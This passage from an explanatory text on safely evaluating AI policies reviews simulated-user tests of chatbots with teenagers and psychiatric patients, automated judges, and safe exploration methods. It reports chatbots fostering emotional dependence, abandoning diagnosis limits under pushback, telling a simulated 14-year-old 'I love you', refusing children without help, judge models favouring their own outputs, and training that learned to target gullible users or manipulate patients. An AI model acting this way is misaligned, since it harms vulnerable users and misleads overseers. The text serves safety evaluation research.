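For policies between these extremes, a favorable estimate can justify a trial if the effective sample size is adequate, the result would hold even with a hidden cause as strong as the known ones, and clinicians find the advice defensible. The 2018 evidence for the AI Clinician did not meet this standard. It justified showing the program's advice to off-duty doctors, as XP1 did, but not letting the program set doses.

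Requiring every policy to do well on old records before a trial can also block good policies, because hidden confounding can make them look bad. In the first example, giving everyone the drug had the worst estimate but would have saved the most lives. A hospital that allowed trials only of policies with good estimates would never have tested it. When experts have independent grounds to think a treatment works, such as earlier trials or a well-understood mechanism, a poor estimate from confounded records is a reason to investigate how doctors chose which patients to treat, but does not by itself justify abandoning the trial.

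## Testing with simulated patients and children

The methods for evaluating a policy from old records work best when a system has only a few possible actions, such as two kinds of help or 25 combinations of drug doses. A chatbot can write almost anything, so after retraining, its replies will rarely match any in the records word for word. The records therefore contain almost no examples of what the new version would do.

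In principle an evaluator could still calculate importance weights, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it writes. But the weight for a reply is the product of the weights for its words. If the new version is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 150-word reply, that reply's weight is 1.1¹⁵⁰, or about 1.6 million. The weights of the replies in a conversation are then multiplied together, and there can be twenty of them.

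The records also can't show how a person would have responded to a different reply. Suppose a teenager wrote that everyone would be fine without her, the chatbot sympathized, and she changed the subject. The new version would have asked whether she was thinking about suicide, but nobody knows how she would have answered.

Evaluators therefore often replace the person with a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to play a patient or child. Like the direct method, in which a model predicts outcomes missing from the records, this approach depends on the model's accuracy. If simulated teenagers don't behave like real ones, the results will be wrong however many conversations the evaluator runs.

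### How a simulated test works

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. Clinicians or researchers write a profile, which covers the person's age and situation, what she wants from the chatbot and what she is reluctant to say.
2. A language model plays her and sends the first message.
3. The chatbot replies, the simulated user answers, and the conversation continues for perhaps five to twenty exchanges.
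4. Another language model, the *automated judge*, reads the transcript and scores it against a rubric, a written list of what the chatbot should and shouldn't do.
5. Clinicians score a sample of the same transcripts, to check the judge.

With simulated teenagers, evaluators can test situations that would be unethical to set up with real people, and they can repeat a situation with one detail changed.

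### Eighteen chatbots and a simulated teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on conversations with simulated 13- to 17-year-olds. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios, and a second clinician checked each one for realism. The researchers turned these into 983 variants, in which the teenager behaves differently in the same situation. The model GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the chatbots on 22 criteria.

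Each chatbot went through the scenarios twice, first with no added instructions and then with a prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17. The prompt also instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. The two rounds produced 32,555 conversations.

| Failure rate across the 18 chatbots | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
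|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Urgent danger (14 criteria) | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic limits (6 criteria) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Relationship with the chatbot (2 criteria) | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| *Single criteria:* | | |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt reduced failures in every chatbot, but it worked best on behavior that it named, such as encouraging dependence. It made no difference to how chatbots responded to indirect signs of suicide risk, which they have to notice before they can respond. Failures to check for injuries and suicidal intent after recent self-harm also stayed close to 75%. Because the prompt combined the user's age with a list of instructions, the experiment can't show how much the age alone would have helped.

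The judge rated each reply as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. As failures on emotional dependence fell, partial passes rose from 42% to 67%, while full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%.

The headline rates, however, reflect a strict scoring rule. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any variant of that scenario, so one bad conversation out of several was enough. When Mock and colleagues compared teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, counting each conversation separately, the failure rates without the prompt were 20% and 24%.

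Without the prompt, the chatbots' failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for one version of Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before replying, and it may partly explain why indirect risk is so hard for them. In 30% of opening turns, they mentioned a detail that clinicians had flagged but didn't connect it to any danger. Chatbots failed in 66% of cases when they missed the risk in their reasoning, 58% when they recognized it but didn't plan everything the rubric required, and 14% when their plan was complete. These figures are approximate because an automated judge labeled the reasoning, and the saved reasoning may leave out part of what led to a reply.

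### What the matched branches show

The variants allow an experiment that isn't possible with old records. The researchers ran a conversation until the chatbot offered outside help, set a limit or asked about something the teenager hadn't mentioned. They then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different answer from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to talk to a parent. Everything before that answer is identical, so if the chatbots' next steps differ consistently over many such pairs, the answer caused the difference.

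In one conversation, a 16-year-old describes nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The chatbot first replies that nobody could diagnose that from a chat, and a test that stopped there would have recorded a pass. The teenager complains of being sent away and keeps asking. Several messages later, the chatbot says that PTSD, or something very close to it, is likely.

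The table shows how much failure rates rose, in percentage points, when teenagers pushed back against a limit instead of accepting it.

| Limit | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | +11.9 | +4.0 |
| Mental health diagnosis | +11.8 | +9.9 |
| Medication advice | +9.7 | +7.7 |
| Medical diagnosis | +7.3 | +4.5 |

Without the prompt, declining outside help raised the failure rate by less than 4 points across all criteria, but by 17.6 points on emotional dependence alone. The emotional dependence rate rose with 17 of the 18 chatbots. The prompt cut the increase on emotional dependence to 1.6 points.

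The overall scores show only that the prompt removed over two-fifths of the failures. The branches show that it largely stopped chatbots from drawing in teenagers who refuse other help, but did little to stop them from giving in when a teenager insists on a diagnosis. The two problems probably need different solutions.

The branches can measure the effect of pushback only after a chatbot has set a limit. A chatbot that offers a diagnosis at the first request never reaches the point where the conversation splits. A small effect could therefore mean that a chatbot holds to its limits or that it seldom sets any, so evaluators need to consider the effect alongside the failure rate.

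### Adults with psychiatric symptoms

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test called SIM-VAIL. The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky plan. They instructed the simulated users to provoke unsafe replies. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total.

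Chatbots scored worst, on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), with simulated users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania. Their replies generally became more concerning as conversations went on. Healthy simulated users who wanted the same things got safer replies. The researchers attribute this to chatbot behavior that most people find supportive but that can worsen a particular person's illness. For example, enthusiasm about a business plan is harmless for most users but may be dangerous for someone in a manic episode who has stopped sleeping.

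They also returned to the first seriously concerning reply in each of about 500 conversations, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, though by only about 0.4 points. The safest chatbot in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 1.02, and GPT-5 came next with 3.02. The chatbots tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions usually did better than the ones they replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

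### Younger children

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, which is for ages 7 to 11 and contains 500 questions based on what parents and teachers report children asking. The researchers put the questions to 13 models. Replies were scored from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support.

When nothing in the question suggested a child, the models' average scores were between 2.7 and 3.3. Adding a hint, such as a mention of a school friend, raised scores by 0.9 points on average. Stating that the user was 7 to 11 raised them by 1.7. Children don't usually say how old they are, so the lower scores may be closer to what a child gets from an ordinary chatbot.

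Of 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be the one harming them, about a quarter advised the child, without qualification, to talk to a parent or family member. Only 31% clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. This finding would be easy to miss in an average.

The researchers also ran five-turn conversations with a simulated child. The quality of replies often fell as the child kept asking, mostly because the models refused without explanation or became less supportive. Stating the child's age raised the scores but didn't significantly slow the decline.

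### Whether simulated users are realistic

The usual check on simulated users is to ask clinicians whether their messages sound real. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) did this for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to adults at risk of suicide. They used 90 conversations and ten user profiles.

| Test | Realism of the simulated user |
|---|---|
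| SAFE-Teen | "Very realistic" in 7 of 12 clinician ratings, "mostly realistic" in 5 |
| SIM-VAIL | Average of 4.15 out of 5 from 27 doctors; 1% of exchanges "clearly artificial" |
| VERA-MH | 3.4 out of 5 for the person's overall presentation, 2.9 for way of communicating |
| KIDBench | 70% of questions clearly childlike, 26% with minor issues, 4% not childlike |

These ratings are fairly good, but adults gave all of them. No teenager checked the messages in SAFE-Teen. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticizes some earlier child-safety tests because their simulated children write prompts the way adults do.

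A simulated user can also sound real without matching its assigned profile. In VERA-MH, the profiles specified how openly each person would talk about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians who read the conversations saw the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. They saw the intended level of suicide risk 72% of the time, and when they disagreed with the profile, they nearly always judged the risk to be lower than specified. This is a serious problem for a safety test because people who only hint at their intentions are the hardest to help, and a simulated user who says too much makes the test too easy. SAFE-Teen addressed this by having another model check what the simulated teenager disclosed and regenerating the message if it was wrong.

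Simulated users may also be too alike. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make them more varied by giving each one a map of causes, drawn from 516 psychotherapy cases. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about his problems, which isolates him and makes the anxiety worse. Some of these links stay hidden until the conversation brings them out. When the researchers ran the same short profile repeatedly, their simulator produced more varied behavior than three existing ones, and 30 mental health professionals and trainees gave it the highest average rating for authenticity. It followed the profile slightly less closely than two of the others did.

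Simulated users share the blind spots of the models behind them, and better simulators don't fully solve this problem. GPT-5 wrote many of the profiles and causal maps that Li and colleagues used for training, so their variety partly reflects what a language model tends to produce. If the training data lacks a new slang term that teenagers use for self-harm, the simulated teenager won't use it, and the test won't show whether the chatbot understands it. Safety training can also interfere with the simulation. Arif and colleagues had to suppress their model's tendency to refuse before it would reliably play a child in a sensitive situation.

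### Whether the automated judge is right

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In VERA-MH, alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main automated judge and the clinicians' majority view. That is good agreement, but all six clinicians worked for the company that developed the test and had trained together on its rubric.

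Agreement was lower in SIM-VAIL, where the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors' scores. The scores of two doctors rating the same exchanges had a correlation of only 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a second clinician. That may be true, but it is a low standard because the doctors often disagreed.

For SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Only 58 compared how the judge and the clinicians scored a relevant reply, and alpha for those was 0.66. This is weak support for automated scores on more than 32,000 conversations. Large differences, such as the fall from 54% to 15% on emotional dependence, are probably reliable, but a gap of two or three points between chatbots may not be.

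The choice of judge can also favor particular chatbots. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models score conversations that included their own, the models scored their own more leniently than the others. SAFE-Teen's judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was also one of the 18 chatbots tested, so its own score may be somewhat inflated.

Judges are least useful for rare harms. The VERA-MH judges caught between 77% and 85% of the replies that clinicians considered seriously harmful, and the main judge raised a false alarm on about 6% of ratings where a clinician saw no serious harm. If only one reply in 1,000 were seriously harmful, a judge like this would catch about 80 of the 100 harmful replies in a set of 100,000 and wrongly flag about 6,000 others. People would have to read all the flagged replies to find the real failures, and they would still miss about 20. The rule of three, which gives an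 upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures, also holds only if the judge misses nothing. If the judge catches 80% of failures and finds none in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound is about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Agreement with a rubric is useful only if the rubric is right. Many child-safety tests count a refusal as a safe reply. Cha and colleagues showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and several thought that a bare refusal could do harm. A child who finally asks for help and gets none may conclude that asking is pointless. The practitioners also disagreed with one another, for instance about how specific a chatbot's advice should be. SAFE-Teen's rubric avoids the worst of the problem with refusals because it also penalizes chatbots for failing to help, but its high failure rates on diagnosis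 still depend on a judgment about which replies are acceptable.

### Running the training in simulation

The tests described so far use a chatbot that doesn't change. An evaluator can also test a learning rule by running the training on simulated users and examining the resulting versions of the chatbot. Williams and colleagues did this and found that training on simulated users' ratings could teach a model to target the most gullible 2% of those users.

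A study from Google gives a more detailed and more encouraging example. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to carry out a first psychiatric interview. They worked in three stages:

1. A language model wrote 48,243 patient cases, each with a diagnosis, a history, a personality and facts that the patient would reveal only if the interviewer earned trust or asked the right question.
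2. A second model played the patient. Before each answer, it updated the patient's mood and honesty according to how the interviewer had behaved, so a cold question could make a patient hold something back.
3. A third model scored each complete interview for diagnosis, treatment plan, communication and safety, with large penalties for dangerous mistakes. The training then shifted the interviewer toward behavior that scored well.

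On 127 new cases that psychiatrists had checked, the average score on the clinical rubric rose from 0.38 to 0.71 out of 1. The researchers also wrote 256 cases designed to cause dangerous mistakes, such as a patient who hides a crisis behind a minor physical complaint. The model failed to recommend urgent care when it was needed in 30.5% of these cases before training and 12.9% after. The trained model still left out at least one critical question in 61% of the ordinary simulated interviews.

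In simulation, the earlier, worse versions of the model harmed nobody. The evaluator also knows things that are hidden in real life, such as which patients are in danger and what they haven't said.

One successful training run doesn't show that the learning rule is reliable. The evaluator would need many runs with different mixes of patients, and a judge that took no part in the training. Even 20 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

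The test also depends on correct assumptions about what users reward. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" more often because people tend to leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant chat. Simulated users who rated replies on their quality would not have done this, so training with them would probably not have revealed the problem. Schmidgall and colleagues avoided this danger by training their interviewer with an expert-style rubric instead of patients' ratings, but they warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to open up could learn to manipulate them.

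### Whether simulated results carry over to people

The same study includes an unusually direct comparison between simulated and human tests. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 cases. Each talked to both the trained and the untrained model without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts and preferred the trained model in 46 of the 60 cases. The researchers then repeated the comparison with an automated judge, and then with both an automated judge and simulated patients.

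The table gives the improvement from training as the average gain divided by how much the gain varied from case to case.

| Who played the patient | Who scored the interview | Size of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Psychiatrists | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrists | Automated judge | 1.48 |
| Simulated patients | Automated judge | 2.11 |

All three comparisons favored the trained model in every clinical category. But the fully simulated test showed an improvement about three times as large as the one psychiatrists saw, and it was almost useless for predicting which cases had improved. Across the 60 cases, the correlation between the gains in simulation and the gains psychiatrists saw was 0.09 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.35).

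Part of the exaggeration probably arose because the judge came from the same family of models that had supplied the training scores, so the interviewer had learned to do what those models score highly. Scores from an independent OpenAI judge also improved on the 127 cases, but by less.

The trained model also behaved differently with people. Its typical interview took 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists, and one ran to 165. The two settings used different interfaces, so the change from simulated patients to people may not fully explain the difference. A frightened patient may give up on a 60-question interview that a psychiatrist in a study would finish, and neither test could detect that.

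Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulation can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. Even the claim about ranking may be too strong, because they compared two models, one much better than the other. That doesn't show that simulation could correctly rank 18 chatbots with similar scores. The human patients in their study were psychiatrists, who may describe symptoms more clearly than ill people do. On suicide risk, Bentley and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether VERA-MH results predict what happens with real users.

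Simulated failures are still worth taking seriously because only the user is simulated. In SAFE-Teen, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote "I love you" to a simulated 14-year-old who kept asking it to, though nobody had told the chatbot the user's age. If clinicians agree that a real teenager could plausibly have sent those messages, the developer has found a fault worth fixing. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because real people may say things that no simulated user tried.

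The product that people use may also differ from the model in the test. SAFE-Teen and SIM-VAIL tested the models directly, without all the filters and hidden instructions that a company may add to its app, which could prevent some failures. An app that remembers earlier conversations could create problems that don't appear when each conversation starts fresh.

### Harm that takes months

A conversation in SAFE-Teen lasts at most twenty exchanges, which a lonely teenager could get through in an evening. The simulated 14-year-old who wanted to hear "I love you" says that they have talked to the chatbot every night for ten months. The test can therefore show how a chatbot treats someone who already seems dependent, but not whether ten months with it would make a healthy teenager dependent, because the script mentions those months without simulating them.

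Running a simulation for longer wouldn't show whether a chatbot causes dependence. Someone would have to program how a teenager changes after a hundred evenings with the chatbot, including whether she sees her friends less. Researchers don't know this, so the simulation would only reproduce its designers' assumptions. Simulated tests can still check for behavior that seems likely to cause dependence, such as discouraging a user from seeing friends, but studies of people are needed to show whether it does.

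### From failure rates to numbers of people

The researchers chose the scenarios because they are difficult, so the failure rates in these tests don't measure how often chatbots fail in real use. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed in 52% of cases with indirect signs of suicide risk. To estimate how many such failures occur in real use, a company would also need to know how common these signs are. Even if the 52% rate held for real conversations with such signs, there would be 520 failures per million conversations if one in 1,000 contained a sign, and about five if one in 100,000 did.

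A chatbot's owner can use its records to estimate how common these situations are, but not to determine what a new version would say. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of roughly 1.2 million people a week whose conversations with ChatGPT indicate a suicidal plan or intent. Mishandling 1% of these cases would affect about 12,000 people a week. Simulated tests can identify the kinds of reply that would fail these people, but measuring whether the chatbot mishandles 1% or 10% of cases requires evidence from real conversations.

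## Collecting live data within a harm limit

Old records can't show how pupils respond to help they never received, and simulations can't show whether six months with a chatbot makes a real teenager dependent on it. Evaluators have to run the candidate policy on people to answer such questions, so the risk limit has to cover the data collection as well as the finished policy.

Companies usually release a new version to a small share of their users first. This limits how many people face the risk, but not how badly each could be harmed. Researchers have developed tighter limits, which restrict what a system may try at each moment based on the evidence so far.

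### A budget for experiments

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) proposed a limit that holds throughout learning. They studied *bandit* problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees the result of only that action. Their example is a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point.

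Under their rule, the program's total expected reward must always be at least (1 − α) times what the old policy would have earned by then. After t sessions, this means

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × t × r₀

where r₀ is the old policy's average reward and r₁ to rₜ are the expected rewards of the actions the program chose.

The reading tutor's old policy has a pass rate of 0.61, so it would produce 610 passes in 1,000 sessions. With α = 0.05, the school accepts a shortfall of 30.5 passes. Suppose the developer wants to try a new kind of help, a short animation, which might always fail. Each trial could reduce the expected number of passes by 0.61, so the limit allows 30.5/0.61 = 50 trials.

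The tutor can't run those 50 trials in the first 50 sessions, because the limit applies from the start. Each session under the old policy adds 0.05 × 0.61 = 0.0305 to the budget, and a trial that is certain to fail uses 0.5795. The tutor therefore needs 19 sessions under the old policy to build up enough budget for one trial.

If pupils do well with the animation, the tutor can try it more often. Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, works like this in each session:

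1. Calculate a confidence interval for the expected reward of each action.
2. Pick the action with the highest upper bound, which is the one that could plausibly be best.
3. Add up the lower bounds of all the actions chosen so far, including this one, and compare the total with the limit.
4. If the total meets the limit, take the action. Otherwise, use the old policy for this session.

An untried action has a lower bound of zero. As successes accumulate, the bound rises and each further trial uses less of the budget. Once the bound passes 0.5795, further trials of the animation use none of the budget.

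A simpler plan is to use the old policy until the budget could cover the worst plausible run of experiments, then learn freely. Wu and colleagues show that this plan multiplies the reward lost during learning by a factor that grows as the limit gets stricter. Conservative UCB only adds a separate loss, and they prove that no method can avoid such an added loss.

The rule applies to expected passes, so the actual number can still fall below the limit by chance. Even a tutor that never experiments has a 37% chance of falling more than 5% short of its expected passes over 20 sessions. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the reward actually received, but it assumes that the old policy yields the same known reward every time, which no teaching policy does.

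A more serious problem for patients and children is that the limit applies to an average, so all 50 failed trials could fall on pupils still learning English. Success also loosens the limit. If the tutor finds a kind of help with which 68% of pupils pass, each session adds about 0.1 to the budget instead of 0.03, which allows three times as many failures. A school could prevent these problems by keeping a separate budget for each group, counting a harm such as giving up instead of passes, and letting unused budget expire.

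### Waiting for evidence before acting

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, allow no budget for failures. In their method, the current policy keeps acting while a program learns a candidate policy from the growing records. After each new record, the program calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance and an upper bound on the current policy's performance. The candidate takes over only when its lower bound reaches the current policy's upper bound. The program can then learn the next candidate from the records that the new policy generates.

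With the tutor's 1,000 sessions, the upper bound for the old policy is 0.66 and the lower bound for the candidate is 0.44, so the old policy stays in use. If the averages held steady, the candidate would replace it after about 11,500 sessions. The empirical Bernstein test needed 7,900, but that test assumed the old policy's pass rate was known exactly.

Jagerman and colleagues tested the method on sorting texts into categories and ranking search results, with simulated feedback. It never did worse than the starting policy. When the simulated clicks were nearly random, the method kept the old ranking on all three search datasets. This helped on one of them, where an ordinary online learner did worse than the old ranking at first. On the other two, the method missed improvements that the ordinary learner found.

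A version that compared plain estimates, without confidence bounds, never did worse than the starting policy either, and it often improved sooner. The bounds may still be needed in a hospital, where current practice is probably harder to beat than these starting policies, which the researchers had deliberately made weak by training them on 1% of the data or less.

The method can't make up for poor coverage either. If the old tutor never gave weak readers a worked example, someone has to deliberately collect evidence on how worked examples affect them.

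### Choosing the most informative data

Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, design a temporary *exploration policy* purely to collect data that will show as precisely as possible whether the candidate is better than the old policy. The exploration policy's expected reward must stay above (1 − ε) times the old policy's.

An action that both policies would use equally often can't affect the difference between them, so trials of it are wasted. In one of their examples, the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the candidate with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. An ordinary A/B test would spend half its sessions on the third action and learn nothing useful from them. Wan and colleagues instead choose the exploration policy, π_exp, that minimizes

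Σₐ (π_new(a) − π_old(a))² / π_exp(a)

If nobody knows anything about the actions, any one of them might be the only one that works, so the exploration policy must keep at least (1 − ε) of the old policy's probability for every action. With ε = 0.05, the tutor has to give hints in at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of sessions, which leaves at most 14.5% for worked examples, up from 10%. If 60% of pupils pass after a hint and 70% after a worked example, this change cuts the number of sessions needed for the comparison by about 28%.

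Existing records can allow much more experimentation within the limit. Suppose the school is confident from its records that at most 64% of pupils pass after a hint and at least 59% pass after a worked example. In the worst case, the old policy would have a pass rate of 63.5%, which puts the limit at 95% of that, or 60.3%. An even split between hints and worked examples would have a pass rate of 61.5%, so it is within the limit. Comparing the two kinds of help takes only about a third as many sessions with an even split as with the old policy.

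In Wan and colleagues' simulations, their method gave more accurate estimates than two other safe methods. Ordinary A/B tests were slightly more accurate when the harm limit was very strict, but they often exceeded it.

When the evaluator uses existing records, the limit applies to the average over all situations, so the exploration policy can do worse in some situations and make up for it in others. Wan and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one in advertising, but a school would again need a separate limit for each group, which makes the comparison take longer.

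*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) extends safe data collection to sessions with several decisions. It also separates the outcome the evaluator wants to estimate from the outcome used to measure safety. For example, the tutor's evaluator could estimate how many pupils pass while limiting how many give up. After every session, the total safety score so far must be at least (1 − α) times what the old policy would have achieved.

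The SaVeR algorithm gives more trials to actions that the candidate would use often and whose results vary a lot, since a few trials are enough for an action that always has the same result. Before each session, it cautiously estimates the remaining safety budget. If the estimate is negative, it runs the old policy. Otherwise it collects data, at first to learn how safe the actions are and later to make the evaluation more precise.

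Mukherjee and colleagues compare SaVeR with an ideal collector that knows in advance how much each action's results vary. They prove that SaVeR's extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−3/2), where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data cuts it to about an eighth, compared with a quarter for the usual approach of running the candidate. They also prove that no method can shrink it faster. For the proof, they assume that there is only one route to each situation and that the chances of moving from one situation to the next are known, neither of which is true of pupils.

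The researchers tested SaVeR in four simulations: an artificial problem with 11 actions, one built from movie ratings, a branching problem with 15 situations, and a small grid world. It produced more accurate estimates than the alternatives in all four, including the grid world, where several routes can lead to the same situation.

Mukherjee and colleagues also show that sometimes no method can reach the fast rate without breaking the harm limit. In their example, the old policy's action is safe and predictable, while another action has a safety score of zero and highly variable results. A precise estimate requires many trials of the dangerous action, but the limit allows only a few, because the old policy has to run many times to offset each one. The estimate still improves with more data, but more slowly. A new drug that is dangerous for some patients and helpful for others could easily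 create this problem. Clever sampling wouldn't solve it, so the evaluator would have to accept a less precise estimate or recruit many more patients.

### Blocked actions and human approval

All the limits so far allow some bad actions as long as the total stays acceptable. Harms that are unacceptable even once need a ban, enforced by a gate that checks each action before it happens.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support via Digital Twin*, built a safety gate for a program that recommends treatments. The gate checks vital signs, dose limits and dangerous drug combinations, and switches to a conservative treatment if the proposed one fails a check. The program also requests expert guidance when the outputs of its five internal models differ too much, which happened in 13% of decisions.

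The experiment used only synthetic patients. Its safety score is the share of proposed actions that pass the gate's own rules. A gate can stop the errors that someone wrote a rule for, but a high pass rate doesn't show that the treatments it allows are good. In the offline comparison, all five learning methods scored 0.999, even though one earned less than half the reward of the others.

The expert was simulated too. The program made about ten decisions a second, so the expert received more than one question a second. A real ward would produce far fewer decisions, but the developer would still have to check that the doctors there could answer the questions carefully.

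The same concern applies when a person has to approve every action. Suppose a dosing program makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are dangerous. A nurse who approves everything lets all 100 through. A nurse who rejects 90 of the dangerous proposals and approves the rest lets only ten through, but still approves 99.1% of all proposals, so the hospital could hardly tell the two nurses apart by their approval rates. Zhao notes that automation bias (trusting a machine's advice too readily) and fatigue from frequent alerts can cause harm even when the program is accurate.

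A hospital can measure how much protection reviewers provide by mixing dangerous proposals for invented patients into their queue. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, the hospital can be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of proposals like those. It should repeat the test after a few months, because reviewers may become less careful once they have seen thousands of good proposals.

Approval also affects the data. If nurses reject a high dose whenever a patient looks frail, the patients who get it will be sturdier, and the dose will look safer than it is. This is another case of hidden confounding, introduced by the safeguard. The program should record what it proposed, what the nurse decided and what the patient received. Zhao recommends deciding in advance when clinicians may override a program and how the analysis will treat those cases.

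The 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth, used a different kind of supervision, in which staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited for access, and symptoms fell more among those who used it. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

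Reading messages afterward can shorten harm but can't prevent a bad reply from reaching someone. It is also hard to scale, since at the Therabot trial's rate, a chatbot with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions every four weeks. Because participants also received staff supervision, the trial supports Therabot with supervision but provides little evidence of how safe it would be alone.

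### Stages of exposure

Zhao calls for medical evidence to be gathered in stages of increasing exposure, as far as the risk permits. The main stages also suit a school or a chatbot company.

| Stage | What people experience | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | Nothing new | Software faults, gaps in the records, estimated performance | How real people respond |
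| Silent deployment | Their usual care or lessons | What the system would do in current cases | Whether its choices would help |
| Supervised use | Choices that a professional can reject | How staff use the advice and how much work it creates | Safety without supervision |
| Micro-randomized trial | Repeated random choices between acceptable actions | Short-term effects of each action | Lasting effects |
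| Randomized trial | One system or another for the whole period | Lasting benefit and harm that builds up | Very rare harm |

In *silent deployment*, the system runs on real cases, but neither patients nor their clinicians see its output. The AI Clinician's developers came close to this when they showed its advice only to off-duty doctors. A silent run can expose problems that don't show up in old records, such as a blood test result that arrives too late to guide the dose.

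Testing a new version out of users' sight is particularly useful for chatbots. A company can have the new version reply to a sample of real messages while users see only the old version's replies. Clinicians can then estimate how often the new version mishandles real signs of suicide risk, which tests with simulated users can't measure. However, the method can evaluate only one reply at a time, because users respond to the old version. The company also needs a plan for cases where the hidden version flags a user in danger whom the live version has missed.

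A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes the same person many times. An app might decide at random, twice a day, whether to send a prompt, and then record what the person does next. If A is 1 when the app sends a prompt and 0 when it doesn't, p is the probability of sending one and r is the result, the average effect of a prompt over N decisions is approximately

(1/N) Σ [ A × r / p − (1 − A) × r / (1 − p) ]

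These are importance weights with known probabilities. Random choices rule out hidden confounding, and 140 decisions for each of 80 people provide 11,200 data points. The design works when effects are short-lived and actions are mild, so it makes little sense for surgery, which can't be undone before the next decision. Zhao also cautions that such studies often measure an immediate response, which may not lead to better health, and that repeated messages can become a burden or stop having any effect.

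To find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent, researchers need an ordinary randomized trial, which assigns each person to one system for months. Randomizing each message would miss an effect on someone's friendships that appears only after a hundred evenings of messages.

### Oralytics

Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, used a program that learned during a clinical trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe the trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 adults recruited from dental clinics in Los Angeles used the app for 70 days each. Sensors in their electric toothbrushes recorded how well they brushed. Before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the program decided whether to send a prompt, and every Sunday it updated its policy using everyone's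 data.

Before the trial, the developers tested versions of the program on simulated users based on earlier studies. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* reports that the available data included brushing records from 32 people over 28 days. In the simulations, learning one policy for everyone worked better than learning a separate policy for each person, because 140 decisions per person provide little data. The researchers repeated the comparison after the trial in a simulation built from the new data. The shared policy was still better, but by only about a third of a second of brushing.

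The trial registered the learning rule in advance, and the developers tried to avoid changing it along the way. This is close to approving a learning rule within limits, since the program could choose only between sending a prompt and not sending one, and its probabilities had to stay within fixed bounds. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, explain how staff watched for problems at three levels:

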